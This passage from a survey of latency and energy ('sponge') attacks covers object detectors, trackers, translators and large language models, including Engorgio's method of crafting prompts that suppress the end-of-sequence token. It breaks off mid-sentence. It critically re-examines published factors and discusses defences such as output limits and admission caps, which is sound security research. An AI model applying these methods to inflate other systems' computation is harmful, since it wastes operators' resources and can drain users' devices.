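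They added a technique called spatial attention, which directs changes to parts of the picture that still have few boxes. The algorithm divides the picture into a grid and counts the boxes in each cell. It lowers the weight $W_{i,j}$ of a cell that is already crowded, or where further changes have stopped producing boxes, and then updates the picture:

$$x^{\text{adv}}_{i,j} = x^{\text{org}}_{i,j} + \eta\, W_{i,j}\, \Delta x_{i,j}$$

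Here $\Delta x_{i,j}$ is the change that would raise the objective, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step.

The main tests ran on an Nvidia Jetson NX, a small computer for robots and smart cameras. Across 1,000 photographs, the attack raised the median time per image from 16.4 to 217.8 milliseconds with YOLOv5s, the small version of YOLOv5, and from 11.5 to 128.9 milliseconds with the even smaller YOLOv5n. In a pipeline that processed the images one after another, it raised the average time with YOLOv5s from 23 to 230 milliseconds, which cut the frame rate from 43.5 to 4.3 frames per second. Attacking only a quarter of the images raised the average to 81 milliseconds.

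The same pipeline slowed down less on larger GPUs, going from 16 to 54 milliseconds on an A100, from 14 to 52 on an A10 and from 11 to 62 on a GTX 1080 Ti. In *Can't Slow me Down*, a paper mainly about adversarial training as a defence, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) converted detectors to ONNX and TensorRT, two formats for faster execution. They still report increases of 1.1 to 13.5 times under Overload, so converting the model doesn't remove the problem.

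Chen and colleagues checked their claim about surviving boxes by changing the overlap limit. With YOLOv5s, the median number of surviving boxes rose from 550 at the strictest limit to 24,381 at the loosest, but processing time rose only from 200.0 to 245.4 milliseconds. Results for YOLOv5n were more erratic and showed no clear trend.

Overload isn't designed to go unnoticed. It reduced the detector's mean average precision, a standard accuracy score with a maximum of 1, to below 0.001, which anyone checking the output would notice. The attacker also has to know the model and craft a separate change for each image, so this version isn't suited to live video.

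### Why 36,000 times as many comparisons take only 2.7 times as long

In *Investigating Stealthy Latency Attacks Against Camera-Based Object Detection Systems*, Xia, Gao and Shi (2026) timed NMS and the whole detector separately. Their attack, Groundswell, is another universal perturbation for driving scenes. It leaves a horizontal band across the middle of the image unchanged to protect real detections. In the driving photographs they examined, the middle 30% of the image contained over 71% of the objects. A wider band preserves more real detections but leaves less room for phantom objects.

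These are their results on an RTX 3090, a powerful desktop GPU:

| Detector | Attack setting | Candidates entering NMS | NMS (ms) | Total (ms) | Original objects still found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | none | 101 | 1.7 | 15.2 | 100% |
| YOLOv5s | strongest | 19,000 | 30.7 | 41.4 | 18.1% |
| YOLOv5s | most protective | 13,000 | 11.6 | 24.0 | 64.3% |
| YOLOv8s | none | 52 | 1.5 | 12.8 | 100% |
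| YOLOv8s | strongest | 6,400 | 5.2 | 18.2 | 21.2% |
| YOLOv11s | none | 50 | 1.6 | 15.3 | 100% |
| YOLOv11s | strongest | 7,500 | 6.4 | 20.9 | 8.7% |

With YOLOv5s, the strongest setting increases the number of candidates from 101 to about 19,000. The number of pairs to compare rises roughly 36,000-fold, from 5,050 to about 180 million. But NMS takes only 18 times as long, and the whole detector takes 2.7 times as long.

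Most of the 1.7 milliseconds for the clean picture is overhead that the GPU incurs however few boxes there are. If the 5,050 comparisons accounted for all of it, the attack's 180 million would take about a minute. The attack adds only 29 milliseconds of NMS time, or about 0.16 billionths of a second per extra comparison. A GPU can work this fast because it makes thousands of comparisons at once.

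The rest of the detector then dilutes the 18-fold increase. Subtracting NMS from the total leaves 13.5 milliseconds for the clean picture and 10.7 for the attacked one. The attack shouldn't speed up the network, so the difference probably comes from how the two times were taken. Either way, the network takes over 10 milliseconds that the attacker can't increase. (A later section gives the general formula for a pipeline in which only one stage slows down.)

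The same arithmetic helps explain the larger factor on the Jetson. In *Overload*, the median attacked image had 24,000 candidates and took 201 milliseconds longer than a clean one. That is about 0.7 billionths of a second for each pair of candidates, over four times as long as on the RTX 3090.

It also explains why newer versions of YOLO slow down less under attack. YOLOv8 proposes one box per grid cell instead of three, or 8,400 in total. A third as many candidates means about a ninth as many pairs to compare, so even a perfect attack could add only a few milliseconds on such a GPU.

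Xia and colleagues take 30 milliseconds as the limit for highly automated driving. On the RTX 3090, YOLOv5s exceeds this limit under the strongest setting but stays below it under the most protective one. The newer detectors do not exceed it under any setting. In their survey, Gu and colleagues caution that no single deadline applies to all such vehicles, since the acceptable delay depends on factors such as speed, braking distance and the control system.

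Two other desktop GPUs slowed down by a larger factor than the RTX 3090. With a fairly narrow protected band, YOLOv5s's running time rose from 10.5 to 46.4 milliseconds on an RTX 3080 (a factor of 4.4) and from 8.6 to 39.6 milliseconds on an RTX 4080 (a factor of 4.6). These factors are larger partly because the clean runs were faster, since the attacked times are close to the 41.4 milliseconds in the table.

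Xia and colleagues suggest that an attacker could put the pattern on the camera lens as a sticker or project it onto a surface ahead of the car. They tested the pattern only digitally. When they darkened the images by a fifth of the brightness range, a pattern trained at normal brightness produced 6,132 candidates instead of 15,505. Training it on varied brightness raised the number on darkened images to 9,555. Blur, glare and dirt would also affect a real lens sticker, so it would probably be less effective than these digital results suggest.

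### When the boxes reach a tracker

Driving systems have to estimate where objects are going as well as where they are, so many pass the detector's boxes to a tracker, which gives each object an identity and follows it from frame to frame. For each new frame, the tracker predicts where its existing tracks should be, matches them to the new detections and starts a track for each unmatched detection. When an object is no longer detected, the tracker keeps its track for a while in case something, such as a passing lorry, has temporarily hidden it.

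To match $T$ tracks with $D$ detections, the tracker typically computes a $T \times D$ table of scores and then looks for the best overall pairing. The pairing time can grow with the cube of the larger of $T$ and $D$. Phantom objects increase $D$ immediately, and many of them start their own tracks, which increases $T$ in later frames. Phantom objects in one image can therefore add to the tracker's work in later frames, even though the detector processes each image separately.

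*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first to attack the detector and tracker together. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the paper reports that tracking took 453.8 times as long on average and the whole camera pipeline 28.4 times as long, 2.9 times the slowdown from earlier attacks. In a driving simulator running Baidu's Apollo software, the attacked car crashed in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% under earlier attacks.

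The survey also reports measurements on a Jetson AGX Orin, a more powerful relative of the Jetson NX. The attack raised the average number of tracks from 20.5 to 1,677.7 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 milliseconds. Tracking time therefore grew by a factor of about 43, far below 453.8, though the hardware and software were different. A standard accuracy score for trackers also fell from 57.19 to 1.08, so the simulated crashes can't be attributed to delay alone.

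Ma and colleagues had tested SlowTrack only digitally and only against known models. In a follow-up, *SlowPerception* (2024), they projected patterns into driving scenes and filmed the scenes from the victim's viewpoint. The perception system took 2.5 seconds on average, with 1,918 tracks. This makes a physical attack more plausible, but the reported collisions again come from a simulator.

### Detectors without NMS

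Some newer detectors don't use NMS. YOLOv10 and YOLO26 are trained to give one confident box per object. RT-DETR, a transformer-based detector, always returns 300 predictions, each meant for a different object. These networks do the same amount of work however many objects they report, so an attacker can't slow them down by adding boxes.

*TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) instead attacks the tracker that processes such detectors' output. Its objective has one term for the number of phantom detections and another for the distance between them. Four phantom boxes at positions 48, 50, 51 and 52 across the picture may merge into a single track, while four at 10, 40, 60 and 90 become four tracks and make the tracker do more work.

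They trained a universal perturbation for each detector on real driving sequences, tested it on other frames, and timed everything on a Jetson AGX Orin. The detectors took between 0.99 and 1.01 times as long as usual, so any slowdown came from the tracker. The table gives total time as a multiple of the usual time, with the share of frames that missed a 33-millisecond deadline in brackets. The column headings show the most the attacker could change each pixel, on a brightness scale of 0 to 255.

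| Detector | Tracker | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv10-n | ByteTrack | 1.47 (0%) | 2.59 (0%) | 6.90 (62%) |
| YOLOv10-n | OC-SORT | 2.11 (0%) | 4.37 (17%) | 13.54 (100%) |
| YOLO26-n | ByteTrack | 1.18 (0%) | 3.08 (0%) | 3.10 (0%) |
| YOLO26-n | OC-SORT | 1.37 (0%) | 5.17 (69%) | 5.09 (72%) |
| RT-DETR-l | ByteTrack | 1.09 (0%) | 1.41 (0%) | 1.90 (26%) |
| RT-DETR-l | OC-SORT | 1.11 (0%) | 1.51 (14%) | 2.19 (78%) |

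A change of 8/255 is a common limit for perturbations that people are unlikely to notice. At that limit, total time with ByteTrack rose by a factor of 1.09 to 1.47, and neither tracker in the table missed a deadline. With OC-SORT, which spends more time on matching, total time rose by a factor of up to 2.11. The factor of 13.54 comes from a stress test that allowed four times as much change.

Another tracker, BOT-SORT, has an optional step that corrects for camera movement, which takes 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of the number of objects. On the same phantom detections, the tracker's own running time rose by a factor of 3.08 without this step and 1.23 with it. A smaller factor doesn't guarantee timely output, since the tracker with this step was already missing some deadlines under the weakest attack.

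RT-DETR's limit of 300 predictions did not prevent the attack from slowing the tracker. In one set of crowded scenes, an 8/255 perturbation raised detections from 22.8 to 65.4 per frame, still far below the limit, and the tracker took 2.22 times as long. Total time rose by a factor of only 1.22 because the detector takes up most of it. A separately trained perturbation of the same strength produced only 36.8 detections per frame in the same scenes, so these factors also depend on the training run.

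### An independent re-test, and what it counted

In *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025), Monteuuis, Chen and Petit tested whether the published attacks on NMS work under realistic conditions. They conclude that the attacks in their current form are "just fantasy". Their framework, EVADE, covers four attacks with public code: Daedalus, Overload, Phantom Sponges and Beyond PhantomSponges. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the tests used seven hardware platforms, 15 YOLO models, three export formats, three image collections and three defences, and generated 114 sets of attacked images. The tests also included models converted to 8-bit numbers, a common way to make a network fit on a small device.

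The attacks did not transfer between YOLO versions, or even between sizes of the same version, so an attacker has to know exactly which model the target runs. This agrees with what Shapira and colleagues found for versions 3, 4 and 5. Converting a model to another export format didn't stop the attacks, and Overload also worked on models converted to 8-bit numbers.

The universal patterns of Phantom Sponges and its successor also failed on a different collection of images, even when both collections showed driving scenes. But the pattern Shapira and colleagues trained on Berkeley DeepDrive still slowed the detector's processing of videos from another driving collection by a factor of 2.5. Differences in pattern strength or detector settings might explain the conflicting results, but neither study settles the question.

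The conclusion about delays is based partly on a calculation. Monteuuis and colleagues timed NMS on each platform with different numbers of synthetic boxes and compared the results with time budgets of 100 to 500 milliseconds. They found that when NMS runs on a GPU, exceeding those budgets would take more boxes than the detectors can supply. YOLOv5 passes at most about 25,000 boxes to NMS and YOLOv8 about 8,000, close to the number of candidates each network proposes. When NMS runs on a CPU, the delay from an attack can reach two seconds for YOLOv5 but stays under 500 milliseconds for YOLOv8, because it passes on fewer boxes.

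Whether these delays are harmful depends heavily on the time limit chosen. Chen and colleagues measured a median of 217.8 milliseconds for attacked images on the Jetson NX, which exceeds a limit of 100 milliseconds but not one of 500. The driving studies used limits of 30 or 33 milliseconds, which a much weaker attack can exceed. EVADE is good evidence that many applications could tolerate the delays, but it doesn't show that they are always harmless.

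All three defences removed the attacks' effect on the number of boxes leaving NMS, but the survey objects that this number is a poor measure of the work done inside NMS. The clearest case is `max_det`, a setting in the software that runs recent versions of YOLO. Lowering it from its default of 300 to 10 reduced the number of final boxes under attack from 152–300 to 6–8, close to the 5 for ordinary images. But the software applies this limit after NMS has finished. If 20,000 candidates enter, NMS still compares them all before the software discards all but ten of the survivors.

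The survey calls such a limit an emission cap because it restricts how many results leave a computationally intensive step. Only an admission cap, which restricts how many items enter the step, reduces the work done there. The software has an admission cap of 30,000, but neither detector can propose that many candidates, so the cap never takes effect. A lower cap would bound the time but could discard real objects in a crowded scene.

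An emission cap after NMS partly protects the tracker by limiting the number of new detections per frame. However, tracks persist across frames, so with 300 detections per frame and tracks that last 30 frames, up to 9,000 tracks could accumulate. The survey reports that SlowTrack still worked against a ByteTrack pipeline with a cap of 500 detections.

EVADE tested only the YOLO family and left out DetStorm, a projector-based attack, because DetStorm's code wasn't public. EVADE's broader criticism is still valid because the original papers omitted settings that strongly affect the result, such as the limit on boxes entering NMS, so the factors they report can't be applied to another system.

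One can find the upper limit on NMS time for a particular device without crafting an attack, by filling NMS with as many synthetic, non-overlapping boxes as the detector can propose and timing it on the actual hardware. If the detector's total time still meets the deadline, no image can make it late by adding boxes. A tracker needs a separate test over many frames, because its load can keep growing after the first frame.

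## Text models: inputs that turn into more tokens

An attacker can make a language model do more work by making it read more tokens, write more tokens, or both. Most of the largest factors below come from longer replies, and their size depends heavily on a limit the model's developer chose.

### How a misspelling becomes more tokens

A tokeniser, the software that cuts a text into tokens, works from a fixed dictionary of common words and word fragments. Listing every possible word would make the model too large, so popular methods such as byte-pair encoding give a familiar word one token and build an unfamiliar word from fragments. Shumailov and colleagues illustrate this with the word "athazagoraphobia", the fear of being forgotten:

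| Text (16 characters) | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Athazagoraphobia | ath, az, agor, aphobia | 4 |
| Athazagoraphpbia | ath, az, agor, aph, p, bi, a | 7 |
| A/h/z/g/r/p/p/i/ | one for each character | 16 |

The typo changes one letter, but the fragment "aphobia" no longer matches, so the tokeniser needs four shorter pieces to cover the same stretch. With a slash after every letter, no fragment longer than one character matches. These 16 characters can't give more than 16 tokens, so the attack can at most quadruple this word's token count.

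The genetic algorithm that Shumailov and colleagues had used on images arrived at the same method and began inserting backslashes into its strings. An attacker who has the dictionary could write the worst input directly, without a search.

A person would notice the slashes, but Gu and colleagues think an attacker could plausibly hide the change with invisible characters or look-alike letters. An earlier paper, *Bad Characters*, used such characters mainly to make text models give wrong answers.

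### One run of the network for every output token

The translation models in these experiments have two parts. An encoder processes all the input tokens once, and then a decoder writes the translation one token at a time:

```
function translate(text, limit):
    source = encode(tokenise(text))
    output = empty list
    repeat at most limit times:
        next = most likely next token, given source and output
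        if next is the end-of-sequence token:
            stop
        add next to output
    return output as text
```

The loop ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token or when the output reaches the limit. If the software stores its earlier results instead of recomputing them, the work needed to turn $n$ input tokens into $m$ output tokens is roughly

$$e(n) + \sum_{k=1}^{m} (a + bn + ck) = e(n) + m(a + bn) + c\,\frac{m(m+1)}{2}$$

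Here $e(n)$ is the encoder's work and $a$ is the fixed work in each decoder run. Each run also takes $bn$ work for reading the input and $ck$ for reading the $k$ tokens of output so far. An extra input token adds a little work to the encoder and to every decoder run, while an extra output token adds a whole decoder run.

Shumailov and colleagues describe the growth in energy as quadratic, which fits the last term. For short texts, though, $a$ tends to be much larger than $bn$ or $ck$, so the work grows roughly in proportion to $m$. They also say an attacker could lengthen the list of numbers that represents each token, but in a standard transformer the developers fix that length in advance.

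A text classifier outputs a label without such a loop, so an attacker can usually increase only $n$. Activity recognisers don't generate text either, but many speech recognisers produce their output token by token. A later section covers attacks on speech recognisers.

### Classifiers and translators under attack

Shumailov and colleagues tested models from FairSeq, Facebook's toolkit for language models. They used RoBERTa for three classification tasks: judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and which noun a pronoun refers to (WSC). They also attacked four translation models built for annual translation competitions between 2014 and 2019.

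The white-box version of the genetic algorithm, which estimates the number of operations each string causes, ran for 1,000 rounds with a pool of 1,000 strings. The table shows energy readings from a GeForce 1080 Ti, a desktop GPU. The last three columns are multiples of the value for ordinary text.

| Task | Characters | Ordinary text (mJ) | Energy, random text | Energy, sponge example | Time, sponge example |
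|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | 15 | 2,866 | 1.06 | 1.11 | 0.92 |
| CoLA | 50 | 3,385 | 1.86 | 2.06 | 1.27 |
| MNLI | 50 | 3,269 | 1.95 | 2.16 | 1.30 |
| WSC | 15 | 4,287 | 3.15 | 8.89 | 5.51 |
| WSC | 50 | 6,003 | 13.50 | 26.64 | 20.56 |
| English–French (2014) | 15 | 9,492 | 2.72 | 4.32 | 3.89 |
| English–German (2016) | 15 | 8,574 | 1.55 | 27.84 | 24.18 |
| English–German (2018) | 15 | 28,394 | 1.36 | 30.81 | 26.49 |
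| English–Russian (2019) | 15 | 33,181 | 2.76 | 26.43 | 22.85 |

On the 2016 English–German model, energy for a 15-character input rose from 8,574 to 238,677 millijoules and time from 0.09 to 2.09 seconds. (The paper labels these times as milliseconds, but using 239 joules in 2 milliseconds would take over 100 kilowatts, and this GPU has a limit of 250 watts.)

Energy use on the short CoLA inputs rose only from 2,866 to 3,170 millijoules. RoBERTa runs once per sentence, and a few extra tokens add little to the energy that run uses. The time fell slightly, but these runs take about 0.02 seconds, which Shumailov and colleagues say is too short to measure accurately.

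WSC is the only classification task with such high factors, and the paper doesn't explain why. The software may score each candidate noun separately, in which case a string that seems to contain many nouns would trigger many runs.

Results also differ a great deal between the two language pairs that the researchers tested with 2014 and 2016 models. On the simulated chip, ordinary English–German sentences used 1,572 millijoules on average, with a standard deviation of 302, while the sponge examples used 48,446, with a standard deviation of 0.06. Outputs of varying length wouldn't use such uniform amounts of energy, so the sponge examples probably all ran to the same output limit, which may explain the difference between the pairs.

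The paper doesn't state that limit, but the default is 200 tokens in a copy of FairSeq's code on Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. The simulated energy rose 30.8-fold, so a limit of 200 would imply ordinary translations of about 6.5 tokens, which is plausible for a 15-character text. The English–French sponge examples used only 8,494 millijoules, with a standard deviation of 166. The search apparently never found a text that made the French model generate tokens up to the limit.

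Several headline figures for this work are higher than these results. In the abstract on the preprint's web page, Shumailov and colleagues give an energy increase of 10 to 200 times. The announcement on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers, is titled *How to jam neural networks* and says that confusing inputs slowed language systems down over 100 times. In the final paper, most of the large factors on the researchers' own hardware are around 30, and the highest is 43.

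### Random text and inputs made for another model

Random strings take more energy to process than ordinary text because few of their fragments match long entries in the tokenizer's dictionary, so they split into more tokens. Shumailov and colleagues compare attacks that use random strings to barrage jamming, which blocks a radio by flooding it with noise.

How much searching for sponge examples improves on random text depends on the task. For 50-character CoLA inputs, random text achieves about four fifths of the energy increase from sponge examples, but for the 2016 English–German model it achieves only 2%. Random text is enough to increase the number of input tokens, but it rarely makes a translation model generate a long output.

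The blind attack, which reused sponge examples from the 2016 English–German model on three other translators, looks even weaker in comparison with random text. These are its factors for GPU energy (the factor on the original model was 41), next to those for random text from the previous table:

| Target | Sponge examples from another model | Random text |
|---|---|---|
| English–French (2014) | 2.81 | 2.72 |
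| English–German (2018) | 1.75 | 1.36 |
| English–Russian (2019) | 2.68 | 2.76 |

The comparison is rough because the two experiments had different baselines. Ordinary text used 9,492 millijoules on the French model in one and 6,147 in the other. Even so, an attacker with no access to the target would have gained little over random typing. The borrowed strings may still break into many tokens, but they no longer seem to prevent the translation from ending.

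An attacker who can measure the target's processing time or energy use does better than one who can't. Shumailov and colleagues attacked the French model with a genetic algorithm guided by GPU time alone and by GPU energy alone. Both versions found strings that took increasing amounts of time or energy to process, though time was the noisier measure. The researchers also warn that energy and time sometimes differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations, so the exact increases may not hold on another machine.

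### The test on Microsoft's translator

Shumailov and colleagues also attacked a commercial service, Microsoft's Azure Translator, without knowing its model or hardware. They fixed the input at 50 characters and ran the genetic algorithm four times in a row, each time for 50 rounds with a pool of 500 strings. The service translated one string at a time, and the algorithm scored each string by response time. If the algorithm timed every string in every round, the four runs took 100,000 queries, half of the roughly 200,000 that the paper reports for all experiments and testing.

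All four runs produced strings that took far longer to translate than the usual 1 millisecond. The slowest took 6 seconds, which gives the 6,000-fold figure. The slowdown appeared both in the times the researchers' server measured and in those Azure reported. Some translations were thousands of characters long. Azure gave the translations of sponge examples confidence scores above 0.9, so a check based on those scores would not have caught the attack.

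Azure's response times rose and fell from round to round, which didn't happen on the researchers' own machines. The researchers suspect that Azure cached recent translations. If so, a string that took seconds to translate in one round would come back almost immediately in the next, and the search would have to find new slow strings.

Stored translations could also explain the very low baseline. The researchers' own models took at least 50 milliseconds on a GPU even for shorter texts, so 1 millisecond is surprisingly fast for a neural translator. If Azure had already stored translations of some of the ordinary texts, the factor of 6,000 partly reflects the difference between producing a translation and retrieving a stored one.

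The researchers couldn't measure Azure's energy use. They suggest that it also rose by a factor of thousands, but they extrapolated this from their own hardware, where energy and time rose together.

Shumailov and colleagues paid for the Azure service, ran the test at night in the data centre's time zone and kept each request far below the limit of 10,000 characters. They then notified Microsoft and shared a draft of the paper. They report that they worked with Microsoft to add sponge examples to MITRE's catalogue of attacks.

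The service has changed since then. Microsoft's *Azure-Translator-Text-translation* page says the service uses dedicated translation models, large language models or both, and Microsoft (2026) describes a feature that routes requests between the two. The old result is therefore weak evidence of how today's version would respond.

### NMTSloth: one small change that delays the end

Most of the strings above look like gibberish, which an operator could filter out. *NMTSloth* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2022) changes only one to three characters or words in ordinary sentences. (This Chen is not the first author of *Overload*.) In the paper's opening example, adding a "b" to one German word increased a public German–English model's running time on a CPU from 0.876 to 20.382 seconds.

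Their attacker knows the model's parameters and tries to lower this quantity:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(p_i^{\text{eos}} + p_i^{o_i}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of output tokens, $p_i^{\text{eos}}$ is the probability that the model ends the translation at step $i$, and $p_i^{o_i}$ is the probability of the token it currently chooses at that step. Lowering $p_i^{\text{eos}}$ delays the ending, and lowering $p_i^{o_i}$ pushes the model towards a different translation, which can also delay the ending because each output token affects the probabilities at later steps.

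The attack has three steps, which it repeats for each further change:

1. It calculates how strongly each input token affects $f(x)$ and picks the most influential one.
2. It generates candidate changes to that token. It can insert a letter or digit anywhere in it, replace it with another token, or replace it with a word that preserves the sentence's grammatical structure.
3. It runs the model on every candidate and keeps the one with the longest output.

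A five-letter word has six places to insert a character, so 62 letters and digits give 372 candidates. Crafting a sentence with one change took 16 to 19 seconds on average, depending on the kind of change.

Chen and colleagues tested three public translation models with 1,000 sentences each. These are the average increases in CPU energy after one change:

| Model | Output limit (tokens) | Inserted character | Replaced token | Replacement that preserves grammar |
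|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki-NLP | 512 | 786% | 3,053% | 148% |
| AllenAI WMT14 | 200 | 27% | 50% | 84% |
| Google T5 | 200 | 194% | 348% | 87% |

Chen and colleagues summarise the increase as 86 to 3,052%, or a factor of about 1.9 to 31.5, although the lower end should be 84% according to their table. That range covers only the most effective kind of change for each model, and other changes added as little as 27%. The replacement that produced the largest increase can also turn a sentence into nonsense. One of the paper's examples begins "Do Hello know who", which a reader would notice more easily than a typo.

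The paper argues that ordinary typing errors could have the same effect, but its own comparison suggests this is rare. SynError, an existing test method that adds random typing errors to make translations worse, raised CPU energy use by about 20% on the Helsinki-NLP model and by 2% on the other two. A typo has to be in the right place to have the effect, and that place had to be found by searching.

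The experiment also showed that computing time grew roughly in proportion to the number of output tokens, not to its square. Replacing one token made the Helsinki-NLP decoder run 28 times as often as usual, and CPU time rose by a factor of 32.5 and GPU time by a factor of 20.5.

### The output limit sets the largest possible factor

The attacker can delay the end of a translation only until the output reaches the limit. If ordinary outputs average $\bar{m}$ tokens and the limit is $L$, then

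$$AF_{\text{tokens}} \le \frac{L}{\bar{m}}$$

Gu and colleagues likewise point out that when an attack reaches the token limit, the factor by which output grows depends largely on the developer's settings. For the same model and attack, a usual output of 20 tokens can grow at most 10 times with a limit of 200, and 25.6 times with a limit of 512.

The results for Google T5 show this ceiling. With two replaced tokens, the decoder ran 4.29 times as often as usual, and a third replacement didn't change that. This would be expected if every output had already reached the 200-token limit, which would put the usual average at about 47 tokens. If the limit had been 512 and the outputs had reached it, the factor would have been about 11. On the Helsinki-NLP model, whose limit was 512, the factor reached 40.2 after three replacements.

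A high output limit doesn't guarantee a large increase in decoder runs, since the attack still has to keep the model from ending its output. AllenAI's model had the same limit as T5, but even three changes to the input increased its decoder runs by a factor of only 2.3.

Chen and colleagues examined 1,455 public translation models on Hugging Face to see what output limits developers choose. They obtained configuration files for 1,438 models, of which 1,400 stated a limit. In 1,370 of those files, the limit was between 500 and 600 tokens. None of the files set a maximum running time, although the software allows one.

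They compared these limits with the lengths of translations in a large collection of United Nations documents. For French to English, the median length was 24 and the longest was 97. If those lengths are in tokens, a limit of 512 allows an output about 21 times as long as the median and over five times as long as the longest.

Chen and colleagues reject a low output limit because it would cut off legitimate translations. For Chinese to Russian, a limit of 42 would truncate half of them. But the longest Chinese-to-Russian translation in their table has a length of 180, so a limit of 200 would have truncated none of them and reduced the largest possible factor by about 60% compared with a limit of 512. The lengths may be in words rather than tokens, and the safe limit would then be somewhat higher.

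The researchers later extended the attack beyond translation in *LLMEffiChecker* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2022). They tested nine models, including one that writes computer code, and added a black-box version of the attack. They report that changing one character or token increased response time by 325 to 3,244% on average.

They also surveyed 20,543 public text-generating models and found that most had limits above 300 tokens. The limits varied widely even among the ten most downloaded, from 50 for GPT-2 to 4,096 for StableBeluga-7B. If both normally wrote 40 tokens, an attacker could make the first write at most 1.25 times as much and the second about 100 times as much. (A later section covers attacks on today's large models, which often have much higher limits.)

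### What happened on a phone

Chen and colleagues also measured the effect on a phone's battery. They installed Google T5 on a Samsung Galaxy S9+ and had it translate a 29-word English sentence and a copy with one inserted character, 300 times each. The original used less than 1% of the battery, and the altered copy used 30%, more than 30 times as much.

At a typical 3.85 volts, 30% of a 3,500 mAh battery is about 14,600 joules, or 49 joules per translation. At that rate, a full charge would last for about 1,000 translations of the altered sentence.

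The result is hard to reconcile with the server tests, in which inserting one character raised T5's CPU energy about threefold on average and no setting raised it fivefold. A full translation of a 29-word sentence would probably take at least 30 tokens, so the output could be at most about seven times its usual length under the 200-token limit used in those tests, or about ten times under the 300-token limit in the public versions of T5.

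A factor above 30 would therefore require a much higher output limit on the phone, an unusually short translation of the original sentence, or some other source of battery drain. The paper doesn't give the phone's output limit or the number of tokens the phone produced, and it tested only one pair of sentences. The measurement shows that one altered sentence can drain a phone's battery quickly, but it is weak evidence that a 30-fold increase is typical.

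## Large language and vision-language models: inputs that prolong the answer

A chat model's answer can be one word or several pages long, whereas a translation normally ends when the whole source sentence has been translated. Developers therefore usually allow chat models far more output than the 200 or 512 tokens of the translation models above. Most attacks on large language models try to make the answer reach that limit.

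### Reading the prompt and generating the answer

Most of these models have no separate encoder, and a single network handles both the prompt and the answer. *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the two stages. In the first, called prefill, the network reads the whole prompt in one pass, which it can do because every token is already available. In the second, called decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, as the translation decoders did.

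A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 14 gigabytes. The processor has to read all of that from memory about once to process a 1,000-token prompt, but a thousand times to generate a 1,000-token answer. Servers reduce the data moved per answer by generating answers for many users in the same pass, but a longer answer still takes up a place in the batch for longer.

The network also keeps its results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which takes up more memory as the answer grows. In *An Engorgio Prompt Makes Large Language Model Babble On*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that the number of arithmetic operations rose almost in proportion to output length in the two models they examined, much as computing time had in the translation models.

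### Suppressing the end-of-sequence token

The typing errors that prolonged translations do little to lengthen these models' answers. On Samantha, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, Dong and colleagues found that answers averaged 150 tokens with the successor to NMTSloth and 232 with ordinary prompts. They suggest that newer models tolerate typos because they build words from fragments. But the older translation models also used fragments, so this can't be the whole explanation.

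Engorgio uses the model's parameters to find a 32-token prompt after which the end-of-sequence token stays improbable. Finding such a prompt is difficult because text can't change by small amounts as pixels can. The attacker also doesn't know what the model will write, since the model picks each token partly at random.

To solve the first problem, the attack gives each position in the prompt adjustable weights over the whole vocabulary. It feeds the network a weighted blend of tokens at each position, and this blend can change gradually. At the end, the attack replaces each blend with the most likely real token.

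For the second, it optimises an imagined continuation along with the prompt, up to the maximum length $S$. It minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} p_i^{\text{eos}} + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{S} \text{CE}(w_{i+1}, p_i)$$

where $p_i^{\text{eos}}$ is the probability that the text ends after position $i$. The first sum covers every position because the attacker can't tell where the ending would otherwise come. In the second, $w_{i+1}$ is the attack's current blend for the next position, $p_i$ is the model's own prediction for it, and CE (cross-entropy) measures how badly they disagree. Minimising this sum makes the imagined continuation one that the model would plausibly write after the prompt. The first sum did most of the work. On LLaMA-7B it produced answers of 894 tokens by itself and 951 with the second sum added.

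Dong and colleagues tested 13 open models with between 125 million and 30 billion parameters. The table below shows some of their results. The lengths and limits include the prompt, and the last column shows the largest factor the limit allows.

| Model | Limit (tokens) | Ordinary prompts | Engorgio | Factor | Largest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 1,024 | 819 | 1,024 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
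| LLaMA-30B | 2,048 | 622 | 2,019 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Vicuna | 1,024 | 313 | 789 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Alpaca | 1,024 | 179 | 954 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Samantha | 1,024 | 232 | 944 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Samantha | 4,096 | 314 | 3,952 | 12.6 | 13.1 |

The paper summarises the increase as roughly 2 to 13 times. The lower end should be about 1.3, because LLaMA-2-7B already ran to the limit on 69% of ordinary prompts. It is a base model, trained to continue text but not to answer questions and stop.

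The results for the chat models also depend on a low temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. When the temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.7, Samantha's average fell from 944 tokens to 406. Answers tended to be either very long or very short, and some of the short ones said only that the model didn't understand. At the higher temperature, adding an ordinary-language request for a long answer raised the average on another chat model, StableLM, from 514 to 885 tokens.

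### A worked case for the output limit

The two Samantha rows show how much of the factor comes from the developer's setting. The model and the method are the same, but quadrupling the limit tripled the factor. At the higher limit, 95% of the attacked answers ran all the way to 4,096 tokens. Those answers alone contribute 0.95 × 4,096 ≈ 3,891 tokens to the average of 3,952, so the factor comes very close to the same ceiling as for the translation models:

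$$\frac{\text{output limit}}{\text{ordinary length}} = \frac{4{,}096}{314} \approx 13$$

If the unchanged attack could still fill a limit of 32,768 tokens, the same calculation would give a factor of about 104.

The ordinary length also depends somewhat on the limit. Samantha reached the limit on 2% of ordinary prompts, and those answers add about 20 tokens to the average at the lower limit and 82 at the higher one. That difference accounts for most of the rise in the average from 232 to 314 tokens. The median, which Gu and colleagues recommend for the baseline, would hardly have changed.

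A prompt that fills the whole allowance is the extreme case. More generally, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give the number of generated tokens as

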